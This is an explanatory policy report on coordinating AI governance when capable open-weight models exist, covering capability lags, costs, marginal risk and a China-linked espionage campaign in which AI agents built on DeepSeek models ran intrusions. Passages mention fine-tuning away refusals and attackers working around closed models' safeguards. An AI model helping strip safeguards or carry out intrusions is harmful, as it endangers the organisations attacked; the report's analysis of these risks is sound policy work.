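# International coordination on AI when capable open models are widely available

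## What are open-weight models, and what could countries coordinate on?

International coordination on AI means that governments, or the companies that answer to them, agree to share information about the most capable AI systems, test them in the same way, or limit what developers may build and release. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Such models complicate coordination because they are available to everyone, including countries and companies that an agreement doesn't bind. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now trail the best American systems by months, so if a company or country holds back, its customers and rivals can already get a cheap substitute.

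### Weights, and what people do with them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and training is the process of finding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations, explains that the developer feeds the model examples, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. For example, a model that has processed enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can recognise a new poem in that style and write one.

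The first stage of training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of its scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it requires, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training produces a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. That makes it a very large download, but copying it costs almost nothing compared with producing it, which is the source of most of the difficulty for international coordination.

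Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images so that it reads scans better. Someone else could use the same procedure to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

With hosted access, by contrast, the user never holds the weights. If a shop's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model, the chatbot sends each customer's question to that company's servers through a connection called an API and gets an answer back.

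In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had its R1 model write out its reasoning on many problems, then used the results to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. Bengio and colleagues put the reported cost of fine-tuning V3 at about $10,000, excluding its initial training. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable models at a given date, open or closed). It also works on closed models, which users reach only through the servers of the developer or a licensed host, because anyone who can query such a model can collect its answers. Distillation is therefore one way to shorten the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in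 an open-weight one.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the public gets. Open source traditionally includes the code and the data, which many AI developers keep private (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Without them, others can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma want policymakers to consider openness separately for each component, from training data to operating records. That seems right for transparency or competition, but for misuse the weights matter most, because a person who has them can already repurpose the model.

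### What a developer gives up by publishing

If someone repeatedly asks a hosted model for help breaking into a water utility, the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. The developer can also run a separate filter that blocks requests or answers even when the model would have complied. If researchers find a trick that defeats the filter, the developer can fix it for every user at once, on its own servers. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can switch it off.

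Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that many safety procedures assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. The developer cannot see who runs a downloaded model or for what purpose. Its filters stay on its own servers, which is why DeepSeek now plans to test without filters every model it may publish, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old version.

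Recalling a model after release works no better. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, turned out after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies continued to circulate, as Shakeel Hashim recounted in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

Hosting a model gives its provider only limited control. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that providers still see little of what their customers do with a model, and distillation transfers abilities out of closed models without anyone publishing the weights.

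Developers who publish a model's weights keep some influence over it, mostly before release. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The reduction was modest, and the model still outscored its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the numbers when The Indian Express published *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

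Licences are less useful. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence can restrain a company that has a business to protect, but probably not a criminal group.

Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in equipment to run at full capacity. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor and filter use if it chooses, so hosts gain some of the control that is lost when the weights are released.

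A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo that release. Developers can still decide differently for each new model. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through an API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

### Four levels of coordination

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest, because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse them once the weights are public. Countries could coordinate at four levels, which differ most in how many parties have to join for the coordination to be useful.

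Sharing information about incidents is the least demanding form of coordination. A government or company that learns of a serious failure or misuse of an AI system tells the others what happened and how. Two participants are enough, because a warning about a new kind of attack helps whoever receives it. Finding the people who have something to report is harder. A developer has records of attacks that use its hosted model, but not of those run from a downloaded copy on the attackers' own machines. Reports of those attacks have to come from the victim or a security firm, so a channel that connected only AI developers would miss them.

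Shared testing methods let testers in different countries compare results. Testers would have to agree, for instance, on whether to remove a model's filters before testing and whether to fine-tune it as an attacker would. This requires the participation of the testing institutes of the countries that build frontier models, and of the developers of closed models, who have to give testers access. Testers don't need permission to test models with published weights, so they can test these models even if the agreement does not bind the developer or state behind them. The American and British governments have already jointly analyzed leading Chinese models. According to Webster, they rated the models' offensive cyber abilities significantly behind those of the top American models, but also noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

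A release standard is a rule on what a developer must show before it offers a model to users or publishes the weights. One developer that doesn't follow it can undo the work of everyone else, because a single published copy is enough to put a capability into circulation. Özcan and colleagues write that without such a standard, one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes it with minimal evaluation. Every developer able to publish weights near the frontier would therefore have to comply, either voluntarily or because its government required it.

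While training stays expensive, few developers can build capable open-weight models, though Bengio and colleagues expect distillation and decentralised training to let less well-resourced developers do so too. Two governments could perhaps regulate most of these developers today. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but it may not want to.

Developers' release decisions also depend on one another. Many proposals are based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. DeepSeek's new policy uses a version of this approach. The company compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model already available and gives weaker candidates the lightest review. When a rival publishes a stronger model, the threshold rises, and DeepSeek can release more capable models under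 the lightest review.

Development limits, which are rules on what developers may train or how fast, are the most demanding form of coordination. Every state and company that could train a frontier model has to take part, because any that carries on will eventually develop the models the others agreed not to train. The parties also need verification, a way to check that everyone complies. Anyone can inspect a published model, but a training run takes place inside a data centre whose owner does not have to admit inspectors.

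Some companies have slowed down on their own, but their decisions did not oblige competitors to wait. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January.

### The coordination problem

Two developers, or two countries, may each prefer joint restraint to a race but prefer racing to holding back alone, because the one that waits loses customers and influence while the other creates the danger anyway. Unless they can trust or check each other, both race, and both get an outcome they like less than joint restraint. This assumes that both prefer joint restraint, which a party that expects to win the race may not. Open models give each side a concrete reason to fear restraining alone. When DeepSeek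 released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests, Hashim concluded that the omission strengthened the argument for American companies to race and cut corners, and that it also made international agreements more urgent. These conclusions are compatible, but they favor opposite policies. The value of restraint depends heavily on leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to outsiders instead of stopping.

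### From R1 to Kimi K3

According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese developers first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Inc. Russia notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. R1 works through problems in explicit steps, and its capability and efficiency shocked investors around the world.

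Governments reacted first to the DeepSeek app. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned it on government devices over its handling of data. Those measures covered the hosted service but not the model's weights. American companies did react to the weights. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company might have been "on the wrong side of history" with its closed approach, and that August OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss.

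Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source and also asked for stronger awareness of risk. Webster takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and risk. This is a more careful reading than the common one that China has committed to open weights.

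Demand for Kimi K3 soon overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights on 27 July let other companies run the model on their own machines. The same day, China's commerce ministry rejected American threats of sanctions against Chinese AI firms as baseless, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*). By 28 July, Silicon Valley was debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

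The commentator Zvi drew the opposite lesson in *On Kimi K3*. He complained that people use each strong Chinese release as an excuse to tell American developers to stop taking precautions. He thought K3 was a poor excuse because he judged it to be several months behind the best closed models.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about K3 tend to conflate three questions: whether coordination is still needed, whether it is still achievable, and what it should cover. The need depends on how far behind the open models are and how much harm they add. Countries can still achieve coordination only if outsiders with capable models don't destroy the reasons to join an agreement or the means of enforcing one. Scope matters because a competitor that makes a development limit pointless may do no damage to a shared test or an incident channel. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, since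 a country might badly need a limit on development, have no prospect of getting one, and still gain a good deal from exchanging incident reports with a single rival.

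## How close are open models to the frontier, and how much cheaper?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. People have started to treat that gap as the length of time leading developers could slow down without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if democracies slow AI development by more than the lead of American companies, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A three-month lead would allow a much shorter pause than an eight-month one, so it matters how testers measure the gap.

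### How testers measure the lag

One way to measure the lag is to give many models the same tasks and find how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months.

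Comparisons between individual models are less certain than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the 158.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in cyber skills alone at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Some tasks need only a technical background, while the hardest usually call for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about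 as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a second-tier Claude model from seven months earlier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The test also can't show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

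The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a larger number for the same DeepSeek model. In May 2026 it put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI borrows a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory, in which each model is a student and each task is an exam question. The method estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, so that the chance of success is

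p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it fell well short of the best American models, but they did not estimate the lag in months (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench, one of the tests, asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best models reached it in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards,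 so the scores compare capabilities, and ordinary customers of those models would get less help than the scores suggest.

The lags measured in the autumn are mostly at the longer end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of its index, from 16 October, and about 7 months on a September test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.3 rivalled the top American models in coding and cybersecurity, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

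The strongest open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 5 November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives it a score of 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a gap of only 11 to 12 points on the same index, and says the model took 93 days to reach the level of one American model. The Tom's Hardware figure seems more reliable because the article gives each model's score.

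### Why the estimates disagree

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train their models to do well on benchmarks whose questions are public. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with models only two months older. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and a private portion of ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that aren't public.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
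|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 on the science, mathematics and software-fixing tests, but scores 14 to 17 points lower on the others. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, so a badly configured copy of the model probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Training towards public tests may explain part of the pattern. Another reason is that all three models score 90% or more on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test, which leaves little room to show a difference.

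A model's score can change a lot when the test changes. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model a score of 55, fourth overall and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that developers cannot train on most of it, and the same model now scores 47. A harder test lowers every model's score, so the eight-point drop doesn't measure how much the model was tuned to the old test. Its position relative to its rivals is better evidence, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models slipped somewhat on the added tests, which include one for how often a model makes things up.

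Some of the disagreement is about what "behind" means. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 reached 51 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's four-month lag similarly corresponds to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The time it takes to match an old score is the right measure for someone who worries about a particular dangerous ability becoming public, while a customer choosing a model today cares more about the current gap to the best model.

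Many of the comparisons are also narrow. The institutes' overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which is a stand-in for comparing open models with closed ones. That substitution works as long as China's best models are open, but Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 only through an API.

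The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after it launched the hosted version, and Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Using the hosted launch date understates the lag for people who want to download the model.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trail by 3%, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark against 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. That estimate came out on 5 October, eleven days before Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months. The two can both be right, because a model can score almost as well as another on a test of questions and puzzles and still be much less reliable on long jobs, where a single mistake can ruin everything that follows.

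Google's Android Bench tests models on 30 long programming jobs. IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单* reports that K3.1 Pro completed 82.3% of the work on average but passed only 24.0% of the jobs. Closed models also struggled, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra passing 28.7% and GPT-6 Astra doing worse than K3.1 Pro. On The Last Ones, a network attack test, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. So K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, but an attacker would probably need to run it several times.

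Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranks lower in real use than in Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5. But IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, though first among open-weight models. Agent Arena's rankings are based on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 real working sessions.

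It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence found a narrower gap than before, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and American companies get better at blocking distillation. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in the company's own test, close to what the leading American models averaged in July, which would suggest a smaller lag. However, independent testers have previously scored Chinese models lower than their developers did. Four to eight months seems a fair range for now.

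### What a lag of 4 to 7 months means

Testers often rate a model by the longest task it can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. Suppose that for cyber tasks this length doubles every 4.7 months. The longest task that a model L months behind can complete is then shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 for a lag of 7. If the best closed model can complete a ten-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about three and a half to five and a half hours.

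The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at about eight months. At that pace, the same lags would mean that open models can handle tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter than frontier models can. Recent models have also exceeded the trend. AISI counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. After a jump like that, open models are further behind than the formula implies until one of them catches up, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether that will happen.

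AISI thinks of the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model and strip out its safeguards.

### Price per token and cost per task

Companies charge for hosted models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In May 2026 DeepSeek's list price for V4 Pro was $3.48 per million output tokens. OpenAI's was $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that CAISI considered close enough in ability and price to compare. Moonshot charges $10 for K3.1 Pro, whose prices are a third lower than K3's, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

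A buyer needs to know what a finished job costs, and the price per token can be a poor guide to that. At the same price per token, if one model writes twice as many tokens as another to reach the same answer, its output costs twice as much. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 87 million. Buyers also pay for input. A model rereads its notes and files at every step of a long job, but providers give large discounts on text the model has already processed. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and about $0.015 for repeated input. Failed attempts add to the cost too.

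CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI found much bigger savings against larger closed models. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other companies' machines.

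Both comparisons leave out the tasks that the open model couldn't do, where its low price doesn't help. This omission is serious for buyers who mostly want help with hard problems but hardly matters for routine work, which probably makes up a lot of paid work.

Among the newest models, the saving at the top is smaller. K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, 2.8 times less than Claude Opus 5.5 (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*), but it is slower and gives longer answers. Costs now vary far more among open models. A run of Android Bench cost $317.40 with K3.1 Pro and $9.90 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which passed 17.3% of the jobs. Each passed job therefore cost about $44 with K3.1 Pro and about $2 with V4.1 Flash. A company that can check the output and discard failures might well prefer the weaker model.

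The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is still far too much for a home computer. Models that people can run at home are further behind the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which some home computers can run, scores 20 on the index where Fable 5.2 scores 65. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models for consumer hardware lag the frontier by a year or less.

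### Who uses open models

Usage is harder to measure than ability, and revenue is an imperfect measure of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That figure misses much of the use of open models, because people who run downloaded weights on their own machines usually pay the developer nothing. It also includes income from the companies' closed products.

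Download counts are an unreliable measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people, while an automated system might download the same files every night and never run them. Routing services, which pass customers' requests on to any of many models, can count the tokens people use, but only for their own customers. Their counts exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open models privately.

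Chatbot user counts are a poor guide to the adoption of open-weight models, because most users neither know nor care whether a chatbot's weights are public. 80,000 Hours reports about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's chatbot and more than twice as many weekly users for ChatGPT. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, but that finding covers DeepSeek's app as well as its open weights.

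Closed developers know who their customers are and often advertise them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists the trading firm Jump Trading, the hedge fund Balyasny and the software company Box as users of Fable 5.2. Moonshot can't see who runs its weights, but its licence may reveal some of the largest users, because any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue has to display the name Kimi K3.1-Pro. This requirement won't reveal use by smaller companies or in internal tools.

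Businesses seem to be taking these models more seriously. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Even if the models are capable enough, companies may be slow to switch. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Bloomberg Intelligence also expects Chinese developers to gain market share, but thinks a price war could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030. Closed developers may feel pressure well before they lose many customers, because buyers who could switch to a cheap open model can use that option to bargain.

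## What harm and what benefit does releasing weights add?

Low prices attract both businesses and attackers to open models. Members of an international agreement to withhold weights would lose customers and research, so attackers' use of open models isn't enough to justify one. Publishing weights would also have to lead to harm that withholding them would have prevented. Hackers broke into networks long before language models existed, and some now rent or steal access to closed models.

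### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the usual test for marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. An analyst starts with one specific threat, then works out how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, estimates how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. Showing that a model can help with something harmful isn't enough, because a search engine might help just as much. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.

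The test is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

The hardest part of measuring what a release adds is deciding what to compare it with, because the right comparison for a single developer differs from the one for a group of countries. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the number of successful attacks by 3%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing, yet by the tenth release attacks are up by 34%. Governments considering an agreement that covered all ten developers would have to compare that increase with a world in which none of them published. DeepSeek's policy of comparing each new model with the strongest open one measures what a single release adds, but not what governments would gain by acting together.

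An agreement can't recall the open models people already have, so withholding new weights could only prevent harm from future models that are more capable or cheaper to run.

### Cyberattacks

The best-documented case of misuse is in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), which CrowdStrike, an American security company, published on 29 October. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a spying group with links to China. The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model plan an intrusion and operate hacking tools. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The controller ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't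 identify. A person set the goals and stepped in at decision points.

CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence of this because the controller intermittently exposed the attackers' files to the internet, which let the company recover transcripts of what the AI agents did. But the attribution and the figures come only from CrowdStrike, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the early reports cited no confirmation from a government or a victim.

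The number of successful break-ins is also unclear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It later gave journalists a figure of about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that includes cases where the company has only moderate confidence that the intrusion worked.

AI mainly made the group faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Commands are a poor measure of damage, since an agent may waste most of them. Still, Meyers thinks the group became able to attack hundreds of organisations at once. He doesn't regard this as a new kind of attack, and he told Korea JoongAng Daily that organisations with good monitoring can still detect and stop it (*China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*).

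Cost was probably not much of an obstacle. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's May list prices for V4 Pro, that would cost about $2,400 if all the text was new, or about $21 if nearly all of it was repeated.

It is much harder to say how much of this depended on published weights. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Vapor Panda may have run the model on its own machines, but nobody has confirmed it. If the group used DeepSeek's hosted service instead, a rule against publishing weights would have made no difference, and DeepSeek could have closed the account.

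In an alert on 13 November, the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems, and that DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated. It attributed this to their balance of ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* recounts. Those reasons apply to hosted models as well. The alert supports CrowdStrike's general account, but not its count of victims.

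Attackers also have substitutes for open models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the framework's documentation describes connections to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Amazon found thieves who stole customers' access keys for AI services, then used that access to look for more keys. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found a group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a technology company's systems, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that hackers want Western models but have to put much more effort into getting past their safeguards. So open models, or at least models with weak safeguards, seem to make attacks easier, but nobody has measured by how much.

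TeamT5 also reports that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of new orders or bigger teams. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time it reported, but part of that rise could be because investigators had learned what to look for.

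None of this evidence is about the strongest open models. In August, TeamT5's researchers had not yet recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. An agreement to withhold the most capable weights would therefore probably not have stopped the October campaign. It might stop a later one, once models as capable as K3.1 Pro become cheap to run. CrowdStrike's account can't show how much more Vapor Panda would have achieved with such a model, or how much less it would have achieved without any open model.

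### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is closer to what the marginal-risk test requires because it includes a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

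Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Even ten successes in the AI group, twice as many as in the other group, would not have been statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could still matter if many people tried.

The results for single tasks, however, slightly favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five. The researchers estimated afterwards that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

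We can infer even less from the trial about the open models of late 2026. If they trail closed models by four to eight months, the best of them should be about as capable as closed models from the spring and summer of 2026, which are roughly a year newer than those in the trial. This assumes the general lag also holds for biology, which nobody has established. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might get stuck in different places and need different help from a model.

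The researchers in the trial compared AI with no AI, but a government deciding on a release standard has to compare a downloadable model with a closed one that has safeguards. Open models would account for most of any added risk if closed models reliably refused dangerous biological requests, but publishing weights would add less if people could easily get around those refusals.

A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that publishing the weights of models that make it easy for amateurs to succeed at making bioweapons would cause many deaths in expectation, because measures like strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA aren't in place. This is consistent with the trial, which suggests that models hadn't reached that point by mid-2025. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that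 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects biology to soon follow cyber in reaching the point where models can do real harm.

### The July 2026 letter

Publishing weights also has benefits, and an agreement to withhold them would forfeit some. The most prominent defence of these benefits is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, during the debate over banning Chinese open models. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026), and more than 270 by 3 August.

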